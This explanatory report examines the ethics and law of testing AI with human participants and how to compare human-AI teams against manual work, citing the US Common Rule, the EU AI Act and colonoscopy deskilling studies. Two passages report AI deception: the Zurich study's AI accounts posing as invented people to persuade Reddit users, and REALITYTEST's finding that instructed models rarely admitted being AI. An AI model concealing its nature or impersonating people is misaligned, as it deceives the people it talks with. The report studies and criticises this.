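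The board weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study could produce. It must also check that the researchers keep risks low through sound design. A badly designed study is therefore an ethical problem as well as a scientific one, because it exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. The board could reject a test of rare errors with ten participants on these grounds.

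Suppose researchers want to plant 200 wrong doses among real patients to see how often nurses catch them. If the nurses miss 40%, 80 patients are in danger, and a pharmacist who catches 95% of those errors would still let four wrong doses through. With written cases, the researchers could learn much of the same thing without any patient getting a wrong dose, so a board should refuse the version with real patients.

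Under the Common Rule, review boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn from a study. For example, the possibility that a hospital might use the results to cut nursing jobs is not a reason for a board to refuse the study.

Researchers must also get approval before changing a study, except to remove an immediate hazard. But an AI company can change its model without telling anyone, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found, so participants may be using a different version from the one the board approved for testing. A board could reasonably ask for a fixed version, or for a rule that the study pauses after each update.

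### Which American tests the rules cover

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, that aims to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A nurse in a simulator and a patient whose identifiable records researchers study are both subjects.

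However, the policy covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and only if the agency has adopted it. Many product tests by private firms therefore fall outside it:

| Test | Does the Common Rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A university uses a federal grant to test nurses with an AI | Yes, though a brief and harmless test may be exempt |
| A software company pays for its own test of a coding agent | Generally no |
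| A carmaker pays for its own test of driver assistance | Generally no |
| A hospital tries out an AI only to improve its own service | Generally no, because it isn't seeking generalizable knowledge |
| A chatbot company shows two versions to millions of users and compares their behaviour | Generally no |

Marshall University's *What is human subject research?* explains that the FDA has its own definitions of research and subject for medical products. These apply to clinical studies of medical devices even if a private firm pays. In a device study, the FDA's definition of a subject covers the people on whom the device is used and those in the control group. That fits the patient better than the nurse who operates the device, even though researchers may most want to study the nurse's behaviour.

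Military tests can fall outside the Common Rule too. The rule covers research on soldiers, but "authorized operational activities" in support of defence missions don't count as research, and each agency decides which activities qualify.

A company that falls outside the rules can still follow them voluntarily, and the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) encourages this. Its Measure 2.2 calls for evaluations with human subjects to meet applicable requirements, including those that protect the subjects, and to be "representative of the relevant population". The framework is itself voluntary, and because Measure 2.2 refers only to "applicable" requirements, it doesn't clearly require a carmaker to obtain consent if no law does. It is useful that the measure covers protection and representativeness together, because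 they can conflict. For example, a company that excludes older patients to avoid explaining the risks to them ends up with a less representative sample.

### When a US board can waive consent

A board can let researchers leave out some of the information, or skip consent altogether, if the study meets several conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires that the research could not practicably be done without this change, and that the change will not harm participants' rights or welfare. If the researchers use identifiable data, they must show that they can't practicably do the study without it. Whenever appropriate, they must also give participants more information afterwards. CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations* also lists the condition that the study involves no more than minimal risk.

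"Practicably" means more than conveniently. CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia, explains that consent can be impracticable if seeking it would threaten the scientific validity of the results. This could permit planted failures, because telling people about them in detail would spoil the measurement.

The limit on risk also rules out the waiver for many realistic tests. Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A nurse reading written cases at a desk is well within that limit, but a patient whose real dose might be wrong because of the study is not. The waiver is therefore easiest to get for tests that endanger nobody, and a developer can't use it to plant dangerous errors in live care.

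The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless and painless "benign behavioral interventions" from full review if the participants are adults who agree in advance and the study meets one of three conditions on privacy. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from a committee that advises the US health department, explains that a board's review of these studies would probably add little protection. Many user tests with written scenarios would qualify. If researchers deceive participants about the study's purpose, the exemption applies only if participants were told beforehand that they would be unaware of the purpose or misled about it, and agreed to take part.

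### What the EU requires for tests in the real world

Whether the European Union's AI Act covers a test depends more on the setting than on who pays for it. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. It may therefore cover a pre-sale test in a real hospital ward, but not one in a simulated ward. Other European and national laws can still apply to both.

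Articles 60, 60a and 61 of the EU's AI Act contain the main rules for tests outside regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes for developing AI under an authority's supervision. The EU amended these articles in July 2026. The new text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Article 60 concerns high-risk systems, such as those for hiring people or policing borders. A developer must write a testing plan and submit it to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. Qualified people must oversee the test. The developer must report serious incidents and fix the cause at once, or else suspend or end the test. The developer is also liable for damage under ordinary law.

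An overworked authority could therefore approve a dangerous test by not replying. Its approval isn't an ethical review either. Article 60 keeps any ethical review that other laws require but doesn't add one.

Under Article 61, participants must learn:

- what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause;
- how it will work and how long they will take part;
- that they can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it;
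- how to ask for the AI's output to be reversed or disregarded;
- the test's identification number and whom to contact.

Participants also get a copy of the dated consent. The list of what they must be told includes "possible inconvenience", where the US rules refer to foreseeable risks. A developer could follow the list's wording and still not tell patients how often the AI is wrong. When authorities review the plan, they could require developers to give patients the error rates.

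People who withdraw can ask for their personal data to be deleted immediately and permanently, although withdrawal doesn't affect what the researchers have already done. A developer should decide in advance how to report results after deletions, as the example of the ten embarrassed nurses shows.

A test can last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The developer can extend it once by up to six months after notifying the authority and explaining why. This limit stops companies from effectively selling a product while calling it a test, but it also restricts what they can learn about rare harms. Suppose a system is used on 1,000 patients a month and harms one in 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one case is 45% in six months and 70% in twelve, and adding hospitals would help more than extending the test.

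Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations or decisions. An employer can reconsider a rejected job application, but a hospital can disregard a recommended dose only until someone gives it. For medical AI, this condition favours tests in which a person checks the advice before acting on it, although earlier studies suggest that many people will miss the errors.

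As an exception, the police can run a test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the subjects and that their data is deleted afterwards. If a face recognition system in a railway station wrongly matches a traveller with a suspect and officers stop the traveller, the test has already had a negative effect. The safest way to meet the condition is shadow mode, in which nobody acts on the matches. But people who don't know about a test can't withdraw from it or complain, so only the authorities can enforce the condition.

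#### Medical devices, cars and aircraft

Until 2026, Article 60 of the EU AI Act covered only the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends the article to AI in many products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Those laws still apply, so a company testing diagnostic AI on patients may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

Under the new Article 60a, each member state can decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in cars, aircraft, trains and machinery. If it does, it must adopt a framework of rules, alone or with other states, and notify the European Commission before using it. The framework must require a testing plan that the developer and the authority agree on, so 30 days of silence from the authority does not count as approval. It must also assign responsibility for the test and ensure a high level of protection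 for health, safety and fundamental rights.

These frameworks must adopt most of Article 60's conditions, including informed consent and the time limit, but not the requirement that outputs be reversible. That omission makes sense, because nobody can reverse a collision and the requirement would have ruled out most road tests, but it removes a safeguard from the tests most likely to kill someone. National frameworks should replace it with a safeguard suited to vehicles, such as a trained driver who can brake, a low speed limit or a restricted area.

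Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the new provisions on testing became applicable. In December 2026 the position is as follows:

| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Articles 60 and 61, on tests and consent | Apply now |
| Article 60a, on vehicles, aircraft and machinery | Applies now, but a test needs a national framework |
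| Requirements for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

Oddly, a company that wants to test a hiring system on real applicants already faces conditions on consent and time limits, but the Act's main requirements for selling such a system don't apply for another year. Until then, some companies may find it easier to launch the product and learn from its customers. The rules on which systems count as high-risk start to apply on the same dates as those requirements, so it is debatable how firmly Article 60 binds anyone before then.

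### How much to say about planted failures

Telling nurses that the AI will give a wrong dose for the third patient would make the test pointless. Even a vaguer warning can make them more alert than usual, which hides how often people miss a first failure. But if the researchers say nothing, the nurses can't give informed consent to the part of the study most likely to upset them.

One solution is partial disclosure. The researchers can tell participants that the AI sometimes makes mistakes, that they will learn some details of the study only at the end, and that no real patient is involved. A general warning about mistakes makes the test only slightly less realistic, because people who use a real product should get the same warning. Telling participants that the researchers have planted errors probably makes it much less realistic, because they will start looking for those errors.

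The alternative is to conceal the planted errors and rely on debriefing, in which the researchers explain afterwards what they did and why. They should tell the nurse which errors were planted, that missing them is common, and that the real system may fail less often. They should do this before the nurse goes back to work, or the nurse may distrust a reliable system or lose self-confidence. Researchers should also offer to delete the person's data. They have to ask participants not to tell colleagues who haven't yet taken part about the planted errors, which is hard on a small ward.

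Debriefing can correct a false belief, but it can't provide consent, because someone who would have refused has already gone through the experience. Partial disclosure is fairer for this reason, and researchers can measure how it affects the results by randomly giving some participants a general warning and others a specific one. Detecting a fall in missed errors from 40% to 30% takes about 360 people in each group. Developers don't need to do this for every product, but a public agency could pay for one such study and settle a question that affects hundreds of them.

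A general warning followed by a full debriefing is usually the best approach for simulators and written cases. In the United States, this could fit within a waiver or the exemption for people who agree to be misled. In the EU, planting covert failures in a real-world test is hard to reconcile with Article 61, which requires developers to explain the test's nature and objectives and has no exception for deception. None of this justifies planting errors that could reach a real patient, because the nurse's consent covers only the nurse.

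### Employees who may not feel free to refuse

Nurses may not feel free to choose whether to join a test if the manager who writes their appraisals hands out the forms, even if the hospital says the test is optional. They may worry that refusing will look uncooperative, or that taking part will reveal their mistakes.

The Common Rule requires extra safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Its examples include prisoners and economically disadvantaged people but not employees, although the list isn't exhaustive. The AI Act requires consent to be "freely-given" and lets people leave a test without detriment. It also lets member states keep or adopt laws that give workers more protection.

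The most useful protection is to keep managers from learning who refused. Someone from outside the hospital can recruit the nurses, run the sessions and store the results. Managers should receive only totals, and even totals can identify people in a small sample. If a study has only one senior nurse from intensive care, a table with a row for senior intensive care nurses shows that person's mistakes. Under US law, one way for a harmless study to qualify for exemption is to show that disclosing the answers would not damage anyone's employability. A record of missed emergencies could damage a nurse's employability, so such a study would need to keep the records anonymous or go through a limited review.

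When a whole ward starts using an AI, a nurse can't keep a refusal secret. A nurse who objects might have to move to another ward, and everyone would know why. It helps to separate using the tool from taking part in the research. A hospital can often require staff to use approved equipment but still let each nurse decide whether researchers may record and analyse their work. This compromise is weaker when the equipment is unproven, because nurses then bear some of the experiment's risk even if they decline to be studied.

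A union can negotiate terms that no single nurse could obtain, such as a ban on using test results in disciplinary hearings. Union agreement should supplement individual consent, since a majority vote doesn't make participation voluntary for those who voted against it.

Better protection may also make the sample less representative, because more of the busiest nurses will feel free to refuse. Hospitals should make it easier to take part without making it harder to refuse, for example by paying for someone to cover the shift.

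### Road users who cannot be asked

Patients can usually be told about a test, even if asking each one to sign a form is impractical. In Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, women could opt out. A pedestrian crossing in front of a test vehicle has no such choice. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Unlike the driver Uber employed to supervise the car, she had not agreed to take part in testing.

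A pedestrian is not a research subject under the Common Rule if the researchers collect no information about them. The criteria for approving a study concern risks to subjects, although institutions must report unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". The AI Act has a similar gap, since it defines a subject as someone who participates in the test. A passenger clearly participates but a pedestrian probably doesn't, so testers under an Article 60a framework could follow every rule on consent without asking the people outside the car.

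Public authorization usually takes the place of individual consent. An accountable authority decides whether the test can go ahead and sets conditions on behalf of everyone who uses the road. The case for this is strong because requiring consent from every road user would end road testing, and developers would have to sell cars that nobody had tested in traffic. People also already accept some risk from strangers the state has authorized to drive, including learners.

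The authority can also limit the possible harm by authorizing tests in stages. Suppose ordinary drivers injure a pedestrian once in 5 million miles, and a new system turns out to be twice as dangerous. A test of 100,000 miles would cause 0.02 additional injuries on average, while a test of 50 million miles would cause ten. The authority can therefore permit a short test before anyone knows whether the car is safe, and require good results before permitting a longer one.

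Critics object that officials may care more about attracting a carmaker's investment than about pedestrians. Residents near a test site also bear the risk, which they can avoid only by staying off their own streets, while the benefits go to the company and to future passengers elsewhere. The comparison with learner drivers is also imperfect, because a software fault can affect a whole fleet on the same day rather than just one car, as a learner's bad habits do.

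Emergency medicine shows how public authorization could be fairer. The FDA allows some research without consent on people who are unconscious and in mortal danger, but researchers must first consult the community and announce the study publicly. Authorities could do the same for road tests by publishing the routes, holding hearings in the affected neighbourhoods and releasing data on crashes and near misses. However, the FDA also requires that emergency research have a chance of directly benefiting the patients in it. Pedestrians get no such benefit from a test car, so authorities should insist on a lower risk to them.

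Public authorization is justified on these terms, but it is not consent. The authority is imposing a small risk on people for the sake of others, so it owes them evidence that the risk is small, a way to object, and compensation if they are hurt.

### An experiment on people who never agreed

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The researchers could have asked the members for consent but chose not to. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that an AI had written them. Some posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers also used an AI to guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts and tailor the argument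 accordingly.

The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told its moderators only after collecting the data, and the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers said they had checked each comment before it appeared and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They did have a methodological reason not to tell participants, because people who know they are arguing with an AI may respond differently.

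US rules didn't govern this Swiss study, but they are useful for examining that defence. Seeking consent from these members might well have been impracticable in CHOP's sense. The other conditions are much harder to meet. Inventing a rape survivor to win an argument with someone who may be one is hard to call minimal risk. Profiling people from their old posts affects their privacy, and ignoring the forum's rules removed a protection they thought they had. The researchers could instead have recruited volunteers to debate opponents who might be people or AI, and revealed which at the end. That would have been less realistic, but everyone would have agreed to not knowing.

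The members also could not have protected themselves simply by asking. In *REALITYTEST*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions. When the researchers instructed AI models to hide that they were AI, the models admitted it in only 3 to 27% of their answers to direct questions.

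An ethics committee had reviewed the Zurich study. According to the university, the committee advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. A US review board can stop a study under its authority. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results formally, so deceiving the forum's members produced findings of little use to anyone.

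### Two studies that describe their safeguards

Researchers on an Iranian study took far more care with a more dangerous subject. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI interviewed adult volunteers about their mental health. A university ethics committee approved the study after a review that was long partly because nobody could predict where a free conversation would go. The researchers first tried the system on simulated patients, including some at risk of harming themselves.

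Volunteers learned before registering that the interviewer was an AI and not a therapist, that the interview might be uncomfortable, and that they could skip questions or leave. They received no payment, which removed one kind of pressure. The researchers withheld only one fact, which of two versions of the AI each person would get. This is the least troubling kind of partial disclosure because everyone knew the main risk.

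A volunteer could end the interview with a dedicated control. If the AI detected acute danger, it could also stop the interview, show a message directing the person to human or emergency help, and flag the session for review. Six of the 113 interviews that ended were stopped in these ways, three by the volunteer and three by the AI. Among the 101 interviews that the researchers analysed, at least one of two psychologists thought the AI had neglected a crisis in two, but the published counts don't show whether those two were among the stopped interviews. With so few cases, these stops look worth having but can't be the only protection.

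One safeguard can also weaken another. To protect privacy, the study's researchers didn't ask for names, email addresses or telephone numbers, which probably made it harder to reach someone who had described an emergency and then closed the page. The records show that the system displayed referral messages, but not how quickly anyone reviewed the flagged sessions or whether the people in them got help. A better design might let volunteers leave a telephone number with a clinician outside the research team, who would use it only in an emergency.

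The psychologists later concluded that 43 of the 101 transcripts supported a possible diagnosis, including 21 from people who said a professional had never diagnosed them. The researchers didn't send participants individual reports during the study. Sending someone an unconfirmed diagnosis from a chat could do harm, but so could staying silent about signs of serious depression. Researchers who expect such findings should decide beforehand how to handle them and explain this on the consent form.

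The *REALITYTEST* study, by a team in the UK government, carried much less risk. Participants only imagined conversations and wrote or recorded what they would say next. They earned at least £12 an hour, and could leave by closing the browser and still be entitled to part of the payment. The form listed who was running the study, what data the team would collect and how long they would keep it.

An internal committee of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the researchers work, reviewed the study's ethics and data protection. Internal reviewers are quick and know the work, but they may be reluctant to obstruct their own department. A US board would need at least one member with no other tie to the institution, and *REALITYTEST* doesn't mention one. Lacking such a member matters little when the conversations are imagined, but it would be a serious weakness in a test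 with patients.

Data handling is a bigger concern. The team told participants in the consent form that only a few researchers would have access to the raw data, and that any public release would combine the answers so that nobody could be identified. It then published the written answers individually under coded session numbers, and it offers the voice recordings to outside researchers it has vetted. The team never collected names, and it restricted the recordings because a voice can identify someone, but participants had reason to expect less sharing.

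The form also directs complaints to the lead researcher. Participants who aren't satisfied with the first reply can make a formal complaint, but it goes to the same person at the same address. Adding an independent contact would take very little effort, and participants are more likely to report a problem to someone who didn't cause it.

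## What does "equal or better than manual operation" mean?

A developer needs a baseline to compare the trial results with. HFES asks for safety at least equal to that of "manual operations", but doesn't specify who does the manual work, which tools they have or which harms count. Each of these choices can change whether a system passes the test. Researchers also need to set a margin, the largest loss of safety they will tolerate, because no trial can show that two rates are exactly the same.

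### Which human, which tools and which harm?

Colonoscopy shows how much manual performance can vary. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) reports that the rates at four Polish centres before AI was introduced ranged from 21.7% to 39.7%, with an overall rate of 28.4%. Differences between patients may explain part of the gap. But if an AI brought every centre to 30%, it would beat the overall rate and leave patients at the best centre worse off.

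An AI system usually shouldn't have to match the best human operator, since the best doctor, for example, can't examine everyone. The fairest comparison is with the people whose work the AI will change. If mostly careful, middle-aged drivers buy a car with driver assistance, its maker should compare it with similar drivers, not with a national average that includes drunk teenagers. For systems that work alone, HFES specifies a comparison with experienced, unimpaired humans. Lawmakers who write standards for driverless cars must also choose a comparison group.

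A new AI system should be compared with current practice, which in most hospitals and cockpits includes some automation, even though "manual" literally means none. Suppose nurses miss 10% of emergencies with paper charts, 7% with the ward's existing alarm system and 8% with a new AI that replaces it. The AI is better than paper charts, but replacing the alarm system with it would make patients less safe. The figure for paper charts still matters in case the ward's computers fail.

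Whether AI counts as "equal or better" can also depend on which harm is measured. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compares 12,214 colonoscopies with AI and 5,390 without. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without. For advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, the rates were 5.6% with AI and 5.7% without, so AI made no detectable difference. The extra adenomas found with AI were mostly tiny. Whether finding them made patients safer depends on how many would ever have become cancer.

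Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are often too rare to measure in a trial. Errors and near misses are more common, but a simple count gives a harmless slip the same weight as a fatal one. An overall count can also hide a rise in harm to one group of patients.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose people working by hand make an error in 10% of cases. With an AI, they make an error in 4% of the cases where it is right and 25% of the cases where it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share *q* of cases, the overall error rate with it is:

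4% × (1 − *q*) + 25% × *q* = 4% + 21% × *q*

If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the rate is 6.1%, well below the 10% for manual work. People would do worse with the AI on average only if it were wrong in more than 6/21 of cases, or about 29%.

This calculation assumes that people working by hand find every kind of case equally hard. Suppose instead that they make errors in only 3% of the cases the AI gets wrong, while their overall rate stays at 10%. Among 1,000 cases, the errors would be:

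| | 900 cases the AI gets right | 100 cases the AI gets wrong | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| With the AI | 36 | 25 | 61 |

The AI still does better overall. But in the cases it gets wrong, people now make eight times as many errors as they would have made alone. The break-even point also falls from 29% to about 24%, because a hospital with more of these cases would lose more from using the AI and gain less.

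People could also do better with the AI than by hand, even in the cases the AI gets wrong. For example, they might make errors in 30% of those cases when working by hand and 25% when using the AI.

Some errors also do more harm than others. The AI's advantage in the table disappears if errors in the cases it gets wrong are on average 2.8 times as harmful as errors in the other cases. That could easily happen if the AI mostly fails on unusual patients who are very ill.

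Error rates with AI also depend on how people use it. *The Competence Shadow* models engineers who look for hazards in a new product. In its model, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%. If the engineer starts from the AI's list and checks it, the pair finds 68%, because the list narrows what the engineer thinks of and management allows less time. If the engineer works alone first and then asks the AI what is missing, they find 90%.

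By the model's break-even formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards on its own before checking its list was as good as working by hand. The paper gives 74%, which doesn't follow from its formula. These results rest on assumed values that nobody has measured, so they show only that the same AI could pass or fail the comparison depending on whether the person or the AI works first.

### On average, or in every condition?

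The AI in the table passes if "equal or better" means on average, since people make 61 errors with it and 100 without it, but fails if it means in every condition, since they make 25 errors instead of 3 when the AI is wrong. The HFES wording allows both readings, but it also requires safety when the automation fails and a person has to take control, which favours the every-condition reading.

The case for the average reading starts from the premise that people want the lowest possible chance of being harmed. Patients arriving at a hospital don't know whether the AI will be right about them, so each faces the average risk of an error, which is 6.1% with the AI and 10% without it. They would therefore all choose the AI in advance, and a regulator that blocked the AI would overrule everyone it is supposed to protect. If one error in 100 is fatal, a million cases would lead to 1,000 deaths when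 handled manually and 610 when handled with the AI, so blocking the AI would result in 390 more deaths.

The weakest premise is that each patient faces the average risk. Suppose an AI cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% for most patients but raises it to 30% for the 5% who have kidney disease. The overall rate falls to 6.25%, but patients with kidney disease know they have it and would refuse the AI. The average reading lets the hospital use the AI anyway, which makes other patients safer but triples the error rate for those with kidney disease.

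The argument also assumes that somebody knows the true average. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn in AI Frontiers that average gains can mask rare but severe failures. For example, suppose an AI prevents 50 ordinary deaths a year but has a 3% chance each year of a fault that kills 2,000 people. Such faults would kill an average of 60 people a year, so the AI does more harm than good. Yet there is a 74% chance that no such fault occurs in the first ten years, in which case the AI will seem to have saved 500 lives. Judging the AI by its average gives the right answer here only if the calculation includes the possible disaster, which the trial data probably won't contain.

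One argument for the every-condition reading is that nobody knows which mix of cases the AI will handle. A system that is at least as safe as manual operation in each condition is at least as safe in any mix of them, so the result also holds for a hospital with unusual patients and for next year's patients. This is correct, and equal or better safety on average does not guarantee it.

Another argument is that the AI creates new victims. Of the 610 people who die with the AI in the example above, at least 220 would have lived if people had worked by hand. They die because someone installed the AI, and their families get little comfort from knowing that it saved others. The reply is that the people who die without the AI have families too, and that refusing to install it is also a decision. Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but doctors don't treat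 this as an absolute bar. Surgeons offer operations that kill some patients who would otherwise have lived longer, provided that the patients understand the risk and agree to it. New victims therefore have a strong claim to a warning beforehand and compensation afterwards, but not to a veto. Pedestrians have a stronger claim because they never agreed to the risk.

The every-condition reading has a more serious problem if the conditions include every case in which the AI is wrong. People who follow an AI's advice will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and will then usually do worse than they would have manually. Almost any advice that people follow would therefore fail the test, and a regulator who applied it this strictly would have to reject nearly every useful system.

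The rule works much better for conditions that people can recognize in time to switch the AI off or ignore it, such as heavy rain, a frozen screen or a patient with kidney disease. If the hospital in the earlier example follows the stricter rule and stops using the AI for patients with kidney disease, the error rate for those patients drops back to 10% and the overall rate falls from 6.25% to 5.25%.

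The most defensible standard therefore combines the two readings. A system should be at least as safe as manual work for every group and condition that people can recognize in time, and safer on average for errors that nobody can recognize in time. The developer should also report separately how people perform when the AI is wrong, and estimate the worst accident the system could cause. This standard fits HFES's concern about takeovers, because a person can take over only after someone or something has detected the failure.

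### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Most experiments on people and AI provide evidence only about averages. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All the experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as varied as spotting tumours and writing text, the paper expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

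People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The shortfall mentioned earlier was 0.23 standard deviations, measured against the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how both results can be true:

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
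|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People working with the AI did better than people working alone on both tasks, so the pair would pass a comparison with manual work. With hotel reviews, however, the pair did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The wider data fit this explanation. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54.

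Comparing the human-AI team with the better of the two working alone matters when a hospital could let the AI decide by itself. If the law or the risk of rare disasters rules that out, the AI's solo score only shows how much the team could improve by working together better.

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents find and read the studies and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The pattern therefore held for a newer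 technology and in an almost entirely new set of studies.

The update also found larger gains when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and smaller gains among online crowdworkers, which is another reason not to use crowdworkers in place of professionals. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns don't establish causes, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others too. They checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

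Neither analysis can show that a particular system is safe, because results varied greatly between experiments and the averages mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. For example, someone who writes a better advertisement with AI counts towards the same average as a doctor who uses it to find more tumours.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback. With feedback, the person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations). Without it, they did slightly worse (by 0.17), though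 neither result was clearly different from zero.

The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Pairs without feedback then fell short by 0.31, while those with feedback came out ahead by 0.30, although the second figure is very uncertain. Perhaps people can't tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one until they see which answers were right. No study in the set varied feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

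Berger and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated what people and AI can do together. That may be true of work where the right answer soon becomes clear. But a radiologist may learn only years later, or never, that a scan showed an early tumour. For that kind of work, the less favourable results from experiments without feedback are probably the better guide.

### When manual skill declines

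All these comparisons take manual performance as given, but using AI may change it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at the four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres installed an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after:

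| Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| After it arrived, AI off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After it arrived, AI on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points after the AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The choice of manual baseline can therefore reverse the result of a comparison with the AI. Detection with the AI was about three points higher than unaided detection in the same months, but about three points lower than unaided detection before the AI arrived. Either of these three-point differences could be due to chance.

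Budzyń and colleagues think this may have affected earlier research. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If those doctors had grown used to AI, their unaided work may have been worse than normal, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Zhou replies that this can't be established without checking whether the doctors who worked without AI in each trial had been using it on other patients.

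There is also good reason to doubt that the Polish doctors lost any skill. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The patients may therefore have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of ability.

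A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers detected no difference between this final rate and the starting one.

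Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. It would still matter at a hospital whose AI fails in the middle of a shift, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones. The Norwegian trial is also too small to settle the matter. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

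*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of skill loss only in the Polish study. One study is too little to conclude that AI generally makes doctors worse, but it is reason enough for developers to measure unaided performance before introducing a system, since they can't get that baseline later.

Suppose hospital staff make errors in 10% of cases before they start using an AI. A year later, they make errors in 12% of cases with the AI and 14% without it, because they have lost some of their skill. A trial run that year would show that the AI reduces errors, even though introducing it has increased them. A hospital that is considering the AI should compare 12% with 10%, but one that already uses it should compare 12% with 14%, because switching it off would increase errors, at least until the staff regained their skill.

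Trials can reduce the problem by assigning AI to some doctors and not others, so that the doctors without it keep their normal habits, instead of having every doctor use it for half of their patients. But such a trial needs many more doctors. An old baseline also goes out of date as training, tools and patients change.

### When nobody wants to work by hand

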